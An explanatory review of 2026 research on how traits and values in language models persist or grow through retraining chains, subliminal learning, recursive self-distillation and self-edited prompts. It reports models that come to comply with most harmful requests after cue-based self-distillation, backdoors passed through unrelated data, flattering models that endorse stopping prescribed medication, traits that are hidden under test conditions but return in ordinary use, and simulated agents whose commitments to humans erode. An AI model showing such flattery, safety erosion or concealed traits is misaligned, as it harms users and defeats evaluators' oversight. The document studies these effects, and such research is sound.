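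### Changing the topic, the prompt or the training

An attractor that comes from the model rather than the prompt should appear even when the prompt changes. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports conversations from February 2026 that test this on a small scale. Two copies of each model talked for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and write code whatever the prompt.

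The experimenters then gave GPT-5.2 a system prompt (a standing instruction for the whole conversation) that explicitly forbade this behaviour. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies were writing out a branching decision system. When the prompt also told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on that subject in all three runs, but they ended up analysing chains of failures in much the way GPT-5.2 usually discusses software.

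A reader of only the first ten or fifteen turns would have concluded that the ban worked. The delay of about twenty turns is only a rough guide to how long such an instruction holds, because there were so few runs.

Training changed where conversations settled much more than the prompt did. The same post examines OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish copies from many stages of training. At one stage of fine-tuning, all the conversations ended with two messages that repeated word for word. After preference training, the conversations covered varied subjects, from programming tutorials to fantasy stories. Later, after a long period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, four out of five conversations became calm and meditative. Retraining a model may therefore remove an attractor or replace it with a different one.

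## Whether trained-in traits grow, fade or hold over repeated training

Three studies from 2026 followed a trait in a model's weights through repeated training, and their results seem to conflict. Models that had learned traits such as flattery mostly kept or lost them. A preference for owls faded slowly over ten generations. But two models that had refused most harmful requests complied with nearly all of them after about a hundred small updates.

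### Seven traits over many rounds

Roe and colleagues tested seven traits: superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a gushing mystical tone ("bliss"), flattery, hopelessness, cynicism about people, a habit of giving harmful advice, and pessimism about shares in the chip company Nvidia. They fine-tuned a model, either Qwen3 4B or Llama 3.3 70B, on a small set of replies that showed one of these traits. From this seeded model they ran a retraining chain with restarts, in which they trained each fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers to everyday questions, such as ones about work and health.

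A trait counts as amplified in this study if its score rises 15 points above the seeded model's in any round from the fourth on. That threshold is generous, since one high round is enough, but it misses any growth in a seeded model that already scores above 85, because the scale ends at 100.

Most traits held steady or faded. When each round passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least twenty rounds. Traits grew in only a few settings, and small changes to those settings stopped the growth. Luckiness grew when the seeded model had trained on 24 examples and each round passed on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 examples instead of 24, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

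Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate how generated text gets into pretraining data. Only 12 of 270 such runs (4 percent) showed amplification. In the clearest cases, a trait grew when each round passed on 30 documents but held or faded with 50.

They then reran some of the chat settings in which a trait had grown, changing only the random numbers. They kept the original seeded model in half of these reruns and seeded a new one in the other half.

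| Trait | Reruns with growth, same seeded model | Reruns with growth, newly seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flattery | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The last column understates how robust growth is. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 18 raises the seeded model's score from just over 5 to above 80. A newly seeded model therefore often lacks the trait, so retraining has nothing to amplify. When the seeded model did become hopeless, the trait grew in more than half of the reruns.

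When a trait grew, the text usually became incoherent. The model with the strongest lucky trait wrote little but emoji, and models with a hopeless trait repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice such a model. In some runs, though, flattery stayed high while the replies remained fluent, and the models praised plans such as stopping prescribed medication. Developers therefore cannot rely on incoherence to reveal flattery, which is perhaps the trait users are most likely to reward.

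The effect of the amount of data fits the theory of iterated learning. Each fresh copy starts with the original model's prior, which doesn't favour the implanted trait, so the trait should fade, but more slowly when each generation passes on more data. Twenty rounds that look level may therefore hide a slow decline. If each round kept 99.5 percent of a trait that began 40 points above the original model's level, the trait would still be 36 points above it after twenty rounds, and the four-point drop would be too small to distinguish from noise in the rater's scores.

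### Why preference training can make a trait grow

The exception was continued preference training, in which each round starts from the previous round's weights. Roe and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 4B with 40 to 160 pairs of replies per round. Bliss and luckiness grew strongly, cynicism grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. Most of the models trained for luckiness stayed coherent, and their word choices at first became less predictable, so they weren't just repeating a few phrases.

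Inherited weights alone don't explain this growth. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they continued training a model on its own documents without rejected alternatives.

A simplified calculation suggests what the rejected replies add. Let d be the model's distance from the original in the direction of the trait, measured in log probabilities. Suppose a round of preference training moves the model by k times the difference between the chosen and the rejected replies. The chosen ones come from a model at distance d and the rejected ones from the original, at distance 0, so the difference is d. If training continues from the latest model, the new distance is

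d + kd = (1 + k)d

and if it restarts from the original, the new distance is kd. With k = 0.5, five rounds of continued training multiply the distance by 7.6, while five rounds with restarts leave 3 percent of it.

Continued training thus amplifies the trait for any positive k, but restarts amplify it only when k is above 1, which requires strong training. In the experiments with restarts, a trait grew when Roe and colleagues used a large set of pairs and kept the learning rate high throughout the round. The calculation doesn't explain why that growth stopped after the second round.

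The penalty in the training rule adds to the contrast between restarts and continued training. In each round, it discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. With restarts, that point is always the original model, but with continued training it is the model from the previous round, so the penalty doesn't directly discourage gradual drift from the original.

In these experiments, a program always preferred the newest model's replies, whereas real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme. But if users consistently rate agreeable answers higher, their ratings push the model in one direction, as a quality filter does. Roe and colleagues advise developers to limit how many rounds of preference training build on one another.

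### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the training text has openly shown the trait. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered, it doesn't have to.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the subliminal learning experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The experimenters tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as pandas, and then have it continue 30,000 lists of random numbers. They filter out every reply that isn't a clean list of numbers and train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They then ask the student for its favourite animal. For comparison, they train another copy on numbers from a model that wasn't told it loves an animal.

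When the teacher's instruction was about Donald Trump instead of an animal, a Qwen2.5 7B student named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But students of teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. The signal is also hard to find in the data, since a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the numbers written by the teacher told to love pandas from ordinary ones.

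Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data. A simplified version of the argument uses Δ for the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the training inputs differ from the student's by JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The component of this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to

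Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or sideways, even if the inputs are only number lists. But it recovers only those parts of Δ that affect its outputs on such lists, so some of the trait may be lost.

A hidden trait can pass from teacher to student even when the two have different starting weights, contrary to what early experiments suggested. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers from various teachers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on data in a different order, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point. A chain of unrelated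 models could therefore pass on a hidden trait, but much more weakly.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that the mechanism that transmits preferences also transmits skills and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger).

A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how each teacher's trait changed the student's probabilities for thirty possible answers. In 75 percent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more, relative to its starting probability, than the one matching the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". Over many generations, a trait might turn into a related one, and a test for the original trait alone would show only that it had faded.

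### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested subliminal learning across a chain of retrained models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 90 examples until it named the owl whenever they asked it to choose an animal. They then had this model continue lists of numbers, filtered out every reply that contained words, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. That copy wrote the number lists for the next one. They ran three such chains, and only the first model in each trained on text about owls.

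In each generation, Vo and colleagues asked 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. They also measured *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. The average difference between the activations of the owl-preferring first models and those of ordinary Qwen gives a direction. The "internal trace" in the table is how far a model has moved from ordinary Qwen in that direction, as a share of the first model's movement. For each chain, they calculated the direction from the other two chains, so a chain's own activations did not affect the direction used to measure it.

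| Average of three chains | First model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100 percent | 56 percent | 21 percent |
| The same, without the usual system prompt | 80 percent | 1 percent | 0 percent |
| Internal trace | 100 percent | 75 percent | 58 percent |

Ordinary Qwen never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. The preference for owls fell most in the first step, when the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers, and then faded slowly.

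Vo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trait was fading to zero or towards a lasting level, l. The equation for attraction fits their data about as well with l = 0 and s = 0.91 as with l = 23 percent and s = 0.73, though the second fit scores slightly better on a standard statistical criterion. By generation 20, the two curves would be at about 9 and 23 percent, so chains twice as long would probably show which is right. The internal trace was still falling at generation 10, but more and more slowly.

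The second row of the table shows what Vo and colleagues call "silenced expression". Qwen normally receives a short standard system prompt, and all the training in the chains included it. Without this prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal trace was still positive on every question, at about 27 percent of the first model's level.

A positive trace doesn't prove that a preference for owls remains, because the measure can respond to other changes too. So they ran a second test. They took the average difference in activations between a tenth-generation model and ordinary Qwen, and added it to ordinary Qwen's activations while it was answering. At the strongest dose they report, Qwen mentioned owls in 19 percent of its answers without the system prompt, a condition in which the tenth-generation models didn't mention them. Differences from two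 control chains, in which the trait had died out or had never existed, produced no mentions of owls. The dose was nearly as large as the activations themselves, but the controls received the same dose.

The most likely explanation is that the models learned to express the preference only in the context of their training. A developer who tests a retrained model with a different system prompt might therefore conclude that a trait is gone when it would reappear in ordinary use. Nobody has yet tested whether a model that no longer expresses a trait in any context can still pass it on.

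These chains probably show more persistence than a typical chain would. Vo and colleagues prepared eight first models in the same way, changing only the random seed, and all eight named owls every time. But the share of number lists that the filter kept ranged from 1.5 to 97 percent across the models, because some kept writing words. The researchers chose two of the three chains because the filter kept most of the first model's lists. In a chain where the filter removed nearly all the lists, the trait died out.

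The results also show a small sign of the shift that Zhao and Zhong describe. In 12 of 360 answers from the fifth and tenth generations, the models expressed a preference for an animal other than the owl, which never happened in 960 answers from the comparison models. In the owl count, these answers appear as a loss of the trait.

### Self-distillation with a harmless cue

In *self-distillation*, a model learns to behave without a cue as it would with the cue. The same model is teacher and student, but only the teacher receives the cue. Developers use this method to build feedback or instructions into the model's weights.

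Let x be a request, f the cue and y an answer that the model wrote with the cue in view. At each position t in the answer, the program compares two sets of next-token probabilities, with and without the cue, and training reduces the total difference:

L = average over y of Σₜ KL( π(· | x, f, y<t) ‖ π(· | x, y<t) )

Here π(· | …) is the model's next-token probabilities given what follows the bar, and y<t is the part of the answer before position t. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), measures how far Q departs from P over all tokens v, and is zero only when they agree. Training moves the model's probabilities without the cue toward its probabilities with the cue, which are held fixed. In a variant called *on-policy* self-distillation, the model writes the answer without the cue, and the two distributions in the KL divergence swap places.

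Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, made this process recursive by using each updated model as the teacher for the next. They trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely, with the word "Excellent" as the cue. They tested the models on 440 other harmful requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. Compliance rose from 31 to 97 percent in Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 percent in Phi-4. The cue "I like Owls" also raised compliance, up to 89 percent in Phi-4.

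Small updates can add up to a large change. The Qwen3 model that reached 97 percent compliance had gone through the 20 requests six times, which makes 120 updates. A rise from 31 to 97 percent multiplies the odds of compliance by 72, which requires an average increase of 3.6 percent in the odds per update.

Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

- With the cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.
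- Random harmless requests, with a harmless cue, did not produce the effect. A specially selected set of harmless requests did, however.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on the first model's safe answers slightly lowered compliance.
- When the original model remained the teacher throughout, with the same cue "Excellent", compliance didn't rise.

The last comparison is the most informative because only the teacher differs. An otherwise harmless cue was dangerous only when the teacher changed along with the student.

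On-policy training had a weaker effect, with compliance between 47 and 57 percent for "Excellent". When 15 of the 20 requests were random and harmless, on-policy training lowered Qwen3's compliance to 14 percent, while the other form still raised it to 72 percent. In a more realistic version, a second model played a friendly user who praised the answers and accepted refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose, to as much as 64 percent.

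The effect also increased with model size across the Qwen3 family. Compliance fell slightly in the model with 0.6 billion weights and rose by 64 points in the one with 32 billion. Scores in school mathematics and instruction-following didn't drop, so ordinary capability tests wouldn't have revealed the change.

The 97 percent figure is a peak. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models that wrote gibberish in more than 5 percent of their answers, then selected the point in training with the highest scores on a separate set of harmful requests. With further training, the models eventually broke down.

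### Imitation without a push, and a cue that pushes every time

One interpretation fits all three studies: a model that imitates its own output has little to push it in any direction, whereas a repeated cue supplies a push in every round. None of the studies tested this directly, but there is separate evidence for the first half. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) gives a short proof. If a model with probabilities p(y) trains on answers y that it has just sampled from itself, the average change to its weights is proportional to

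Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero. Individual samples still move the weights by chance. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that the expected weights after each step equal the current ones, which makes the process a random walk, although its step size can change.

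An experiment in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* agrees with the proof. When the model trained once on exact samples of its own answers, their average randomness stayed level over four rounds. When it trained twice on each answer and sampling excluded unlikely tokens, the model became steadily more certain. Real training often departs from pure imitation in such ways, and each departure can push the model in a particular direction.

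With d again as the distance from the original model, and b as the shift that a cue causes, the simplest version of the interpretation predicts these patterns:

| Training | Distance after the next round | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with restarts | kd | fades if k is below 1 |
| Imitation with continued weights | d + noise | random walk |
| Preference for the latest model's replies, continued weights | (1 + k)d | grows ever faster |
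| Self-distillation with a cue, fixed teacher | approaches b | stops at b |
| Self-distillation with a cue, moving teacher | d + b | directed drift |

In the first row, k is the fraction of the trait that a fresh copy picks up, which was about 0.9 in the later owl generations. The two rows on self-distillation differ because the teacher is fixed in one and moves in the other. A student with a fixed teacher has nothing left to learn once it behaves without the cue as the teacher does with the cue. A moving teacher adds the cue's effect to whatever the student has already absorbed.

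*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related method, in which the teacher exaggerates the difference between the student and a fixed reference. If the program recalculates the teacher each time the student catches up, the difference grows by a factor of 1 + w per round without settling, where w is the strength of the exaggeration. If the teacher never changes, the student catches up and stays near it.

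A teacher that changes during training can also build up changes that developers want. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a model whose teacher changed at every step averaged 66 percent on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 41 percent for a model with a fixed teacher. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) gave a fixed teacher a safety-related context. The resulting models were safer, and their reasoning suffered less than with other distillation methods.

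### Where the interpretation may fail

Before any retraining, adding the harmless cue "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the prompt left the models' compliance about the same or lowered it. If b were constant, repeated training should therefore have left the models as safe as before or made them safer. The cue's effect must change as the weights change, or the cue must first alter something other than compliance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the models' probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. They suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of these tokens and that repeated training amplifies the shift.

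Another possibility is that the moving teacher makes training unstable. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that using the student as its own teacher can rapidly amplify small random changes until training fails. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) reports a collapse when the teacher changes every step or two, and better results when it stays fixed for 50 steps at a time. Since the models initially refused all the training requests, almost any large disturbance might weaken those refusals, whatever the cue. The results with the refusal cue and with random harmless requests count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

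Evidence on gender bias challenges the claim that a model's traits change little when it is trained to imitate its own outputs. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on professional biographies it had written. They used a gap index to measure how unequally it recognised the occupations of men and women. In two of the chains, the weights carried over from round to round. In one, the model completed the openings of human biographies, and the index rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, and the index rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. A second measure of social bias rose in both chains and stayed above its starting level.

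These numbers call for some caution because one round of training on human biographies had already raised the gap index from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as the first round on generated completions did. The model also lost general knowledge as the rounds went on, so some of the later changes may reflect its overall decline.

Still, a stereotype differs from an implanted love of owls because the original model already has the stereotype as part of its prior. In a chain that restarts from that model, the theory of iterated learning predicts that implanted traits fade, while biases already in the prior can persist or, if the model favours likely answers, grow. That would explain why the traits in Roe and colleagues' chains mostly didn't grow, while some bias grew in chains with restarts, as Proskurina and colleagues also report. It doesn't by itself explain the rise in chains where each round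 continues from the previous round's weights.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would add a harmless cue to an ordinary retraining chain. In each round, a model would write answers with the cue in view, and the next model would train on those answers without seeing the cue. A second set of chains would use no cue, and a third would use a new, unrelated harmless cue in every round. All chains would use the same requests and amount of training. Half would carry weights over from round to round, and the other half would restart each round. Self-distillation can't provide the no-cue comparison, because without a cue the teacher and student would be identical and the loss would be exactly zero.

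If a repeated cue pushes a model in one direction, chains that keep the same cue and start each round from the previous round's weights should all move in that direction, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of rounds. Chains with changing cues should spread apart, with a much smaller average shift, unless the harmless cues all happen to push the same way. Chains without a cue should spread only slowly, as in a random walk. If compliance rises just as fast without a cue, the cause is retraining itself rather than the cue.

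The experimenters could also remove the cue halfway through. If the trait then stays at the same level, the cue was driving its growth. If the trait keeps growing, it has become self-reinforcing. If it falls back, it had stayed close to an attractor in the original model, a stable state to which the model tends to return.

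## What happens to stated values when a model rewrites its own instructions

A model with fixed weights can change its later behaviour if it can edit its own system prompt. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models edit their prompts repeatedly. Most of the values the models shared appeared in the first version each one wrote. Some models soon stopped making changes, while others kept revising the text until the experiment ended.

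### The editing loop

Every run began with an empty system prompt. In each round, the model read the current prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft. It could then save the draft as the next version, with a note for the next round, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. The program normally stopped runs at 20 versions.

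Stroganov tried three directives. "Freedom" set no goal. Under "happiness", the model was instructed to make itself happier, and under "improvement", to make itself better, whatever it took that to mean. All three directives explicitly allowed the model to stop. Each model had three runs under each directive, for a total of 54 runs.

| Model | Runs stopped by the model: freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Drafts not saved |
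|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 72 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 68 percent |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18 percent |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 16 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 44 percent |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 percent |

Both Claude models stopped in all nine of their runs, usually within three versions, while GPT-4o stopped in one of nine. To see whether GPT-4o would stop on its own past the limit, Stroganov extended one of its improvement runs to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop.

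The gap between nine of nine and one of nine is too large to be chance. The results for individual cells are much less certain, because a model with a 50% chance of stopping in each run would continue in all three runs one time in eight.

These runs ended when the model judged its prompt good enough, so the final prompt may not be a fixed point. Starting a new run from that prompt would show whether the model would revise it further, but all 54 runs started from an empty prompt.

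The models also based this judgement on little evidence, usually treating a single conversation per test as decisive. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes from the improvement runs and found none in which they considered whether an apparent difference between two prompts might be due to chance.

The models that always stopped also rejected the most drafts. This is partly because any drafts from the round in which a model stops count as rejected, so the pattern may not mean that self-criticism leads to stopping.

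### What the other models kept changing

GPT-4o mostly replaced words. In its improvement runs, about 30 percent of the distinct words in a typical version were new. The prompts in the longest run mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words. GPT-4o's note described the change from version 49 to version 50 of that run as a "remarkable evolution", but both versions had the same eight sections, with "Adaptive" replaced by "Dynamic" and similar swaps.

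Under the improvement directive, Grok-4 kept extending a list of things to promote, and one new version differed from the last only by the words "health literacy". GPT-5.1 also added text under the happiness directive, giving itself permissions such as "It is okay to plainly like how you work." Its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800 in 20 versions, a directed drift in length that showed no sign of leveling off.

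Under the happiness directive, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a series of personas and criticised each one when it introduced the next. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. In one run, the Gardener or a similar persona appeared in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, with Weavers, Prisms and Resonators in between.

The other two happiness runs ended with a persona devoted to resonance and one called the Stellar Prism. Both resemble figures from the first run, which suggests that this loose cycle is a tendency of the model rather than an accident of one run. Three runs of 20 versions aren't enough to show how stable the cycle is, but it resembles the way paraphrases can alternate between two wordings.

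### Which values stayed

To find out which values the models wrote down, Stroganov had a language model split the first and last prompt of each run into single statements and name the value in each. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs and were already present in the first versions. Helpfulness did not meet this threshold because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power.

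The values in between were less steady. Stroganov searched every version for keywords from four core families: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 48 runs with more than one version, at least one family present in one version was missing from the next. The other six of the 54 runs had only one version, so they couldn't show a loss.

The Claude models lost families mainly by shortening their prompts. In one happiness run, Sonnet's prompt shrank from 371 words in version 2 to eight in version 6: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini dropped and added families at about the same rate, so their totals stayed roughly level. Across the runs, models most often added adaptability, safety and care later, though this trend was mild.

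Keyword counts can both overstate and understate such changes. If a model replaces "honest" with "accurate", the count shows a lost value, even though both words count as honesty when whole statements are classified. The count can also miss a lost value, because "harm" anywhere in the text registers as a sign of safety, even within "harmony", a word in one of Grok's final happiness prompts.

The counts also don't capture changes in how a model describes itself. In one happiness run, the early versions of GPT-4o's prompt called it an AI. By version 10, all references to being an AI were gone, and the last version reads like a human's philosophy of wellness. The directive had a large effect here too. In the improvement runs, 99 percent of prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31 percent in the happiness runs.

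### Does each model have its own attractor?

If each model tends toward its own set of values, two runs of the same model should produce more similar final prompts than runs of different models. Stroganov tested this with 14 keyword families, comparing final prompts in pairs and dividing the number of families found in both prompts by the number found in either. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. Two prompts with eight families each would score 0.60 if they shared six and 0.45 if they shared five, so the difference is about one family.

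Stroganov shuffled the model labels and found that chance almost never produces a gap this large. But differences in prompt length could produce one. Suppose long prompts mention each family with a probability of 0.9 and short ones with a probability of 0.3, whatever the model's values are. Two long prompts score about 0.82, two short ones about 0.18, and a long and a short one about 0.29. If one model always writes long prompts and another always writes short ones, pairs of runs from the same model average 0.50 and pairs from different models average 0.29.

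The results for individual models fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 wrote the longest prompts and had the highest overlap (0.77). Sonnet had the lowest overlap (0.28), and some of its happiness prompts were extremely short.

Another comparison depends less on length. Stroganov asked five of the models directly about their values, without the editing loop, and compared each model's final prompts with the answers of all five. Each model's prompts were closest to its own answers, though the margins were only 0.03 to 0.17. This supports the idea that the loop brings out leanings a model already has, much as iterated learning reveals a prior.

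The evidence doesn't establish that these leanings are attractors, because every run had the same starting point. A run that began with a prompt full of unusual values would show whether the model returns to its usual values or keeps the ones in the prompt.

### Do new words mean new behaviour?

Stroganov also checked whether the edits changed the model's answers. For 58 of the steps between versions in the improvement runs, the model answered one or two of its own test questions under both the old and new prompts. A judge then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. The judge saw each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

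| Model | New answer better | Old answer better | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

For GPT-4o, the judge could not reliably tell the new answer from the old one in any of 20 steps between the start of a run and version 96. Stroganov concludes that GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt while its answers stayed the same.

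The result is weaker than it looks, because the judge was GPT-4o itself. If it had picked at random between equally good answers, it would have chosen the same answer in both orders about half the time, and the chance of 20 reversals in a row would have been about one in a million. The judge must have strongly favoured a position, such as the answer it saw first. The answers may still have differed, but by too little to overcome that preference.

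The test also compared only neighbouring versions, so it could miss a slow cumulative change. Comparing version 1 with version 101 would be more informative. The judge also chose the better answer, but two equally good answers can express different values.

The results for Claude provide little evidence about repeated editing, because most of its comparisons were between the first version of the prompt and no prompt. Only six of the 18 comparisons for Opus and Sonnet involved a later edit. Of those, two came out better, two worse and two undecided.

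### Notes that change what an agent does

Other experiments show that text a model carries from one task to the next can change its actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about costs. The agents then chose worse tool settings where these traits were irrelevant. This happened in all eight models tested, at rates of 38 to 83 percent, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the notes were neutral.

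If an agent's notes affect its behaviour, restoring its original instructions may not restore its original behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced a cautious self-description with a decisive one and let GPT-4.1 mini collect notes on users who wanted quick, confident answers. A second model's rating of how decisive the answers were rose from 2.0 to 7.0. When Tallam restored the cautious description but kept the notes, the rating fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained.

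This test used only five tasks, and it doesn't show that the edited self-description had a lasting influence. The notes recorded a wish for speed and confidence, so they might have had the same effect even if nobody had changed the description. In a follow-up with two other models, Tallam used general technical notes instead, but could not separate their effect from the effect of adding any text to the input.

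Summarising an agent's history doesn't reliably remove such changes either. In long coding sessions, software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that some models drift from their usual assistant persona in these sessions, and that 169 such summaries changed the drift score by only −0.03 on average. This is within the 0.08 margin set in advance as negligible, although an average near zero could hide increases and decreases that cancel out.

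*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries could strengthen a mild preference until the agent acts against the user's wishes, but its example is an illustration rather than a measured result.

### Agents that revise their own moral rules

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied changes to written values directly. It placed 25 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with scarce water. Each agent had a profile of its values and moral boundaries. After collecting enough important memories, an agent could revise a working copy of its profile while the original stayed in view.

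In a test that varied how many memories an agent needed before it could revise its profile, only 8 of 75 agents made changes, and more did so when they needed fewer memories. The low number is weak evidence of stable values, because the runs were short and many agents died or never got the chance to revise.

In a longer set of runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." A few agents with ruthless profiles added rules that protected others. Ng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from the model's training, from the desert story or from the request to compare two profiles, which may suggest that something should have changed. They also didn't establish that the new rules changed what the agents did.

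### A value inserted at the start

In these studies the models chose their own edits, so nobody knew in advance which value to track. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, inserted a known value and measured how much of it survived. Three copies of Qwen3 8B worked in sequence on short opinion pieces about subjects such as remote work. The first wrote an outline, the second turned it into a draft, and the third polished the draft. In half of the 36 runs, the first copy's system prompt told it to hold a certain value strongly, and the other two copies were not told about the value. GPT-5 mini rated how strongly each text supported the value, from 1 to 7.

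| Value | Inserted? | Outline | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment from worldly concerns | no | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment from worldly concerns | yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | no | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security | yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The inserted values passed through almost unchanged, and the runs without them did not drift. But scores at the top of the scale can't show a value getting stronger and may hide some weakening. Three stages are also too few to reveal slow drift in the runs without an inserted value.

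Liu and colleagues chose these two values because models adopt them easily from others. To measure this, they showed an agent five other agents' answers to questions about a value and calculated how much its own score changed for each one-point change in theirs. This slope, β, corresponds to s in the earlier equation. It was 0.99 for detachment and 0.81 for national security.

They also followed three values with different slopes through successive layers of agents. If each step keeps a fraction β of a shift, 94 percent of it remains after three steps at β = 0.98, but only 2 percent at β = 0.28. The results broadly followed this pattern, with the shift in the high-slope value persisting and the low-slope value soon returning to its usual level. Values concerned with the welfare of others had the lowest slopes on average, so they were harder to shift.

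Values persisted better in the writing experiment than these slopes predict. For national security, two steps at β = 0.81 should leave about 66 percent of the inserted shift, which would put the final text near 6 instead of 7. This is probably because the outline fixed the argument and the last copy was instructed not to add new claims, so the two later stages were unlikely to change it much. How quickly a value fades therefore depends on the task as well as on the value and the model.

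### When some versions spread faster than others

The clearest decline in written principles occurred in an experiment that combined rewriting with competition. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulated 100 farms, each run by an OpenAI model with its own short list of principles. In the simplest version, every farm started with a rule to give at least half of its beer to humans. After each of 100 rounds, the model revised every farm's list and was told to keep existing principles unless it could merge them without losing information.

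By the last 20 rounds, the farms were giving humans only about 6 percent. Few lists turned openly selfish all at once. More often, the commitment weakened, became conditional, or was replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Rules against trading with selfish farms slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

This is directed drift, caused both by rewriting and by how farms were replaced. In each round, 40 farms closed and new ones copied the principles of farms that had invested more in expansion. A farm that kept all its beer could invest twice as much as one that gave half away. If farms closed at random, the number of these selfish farms would at first grow by about 40 percent per round.

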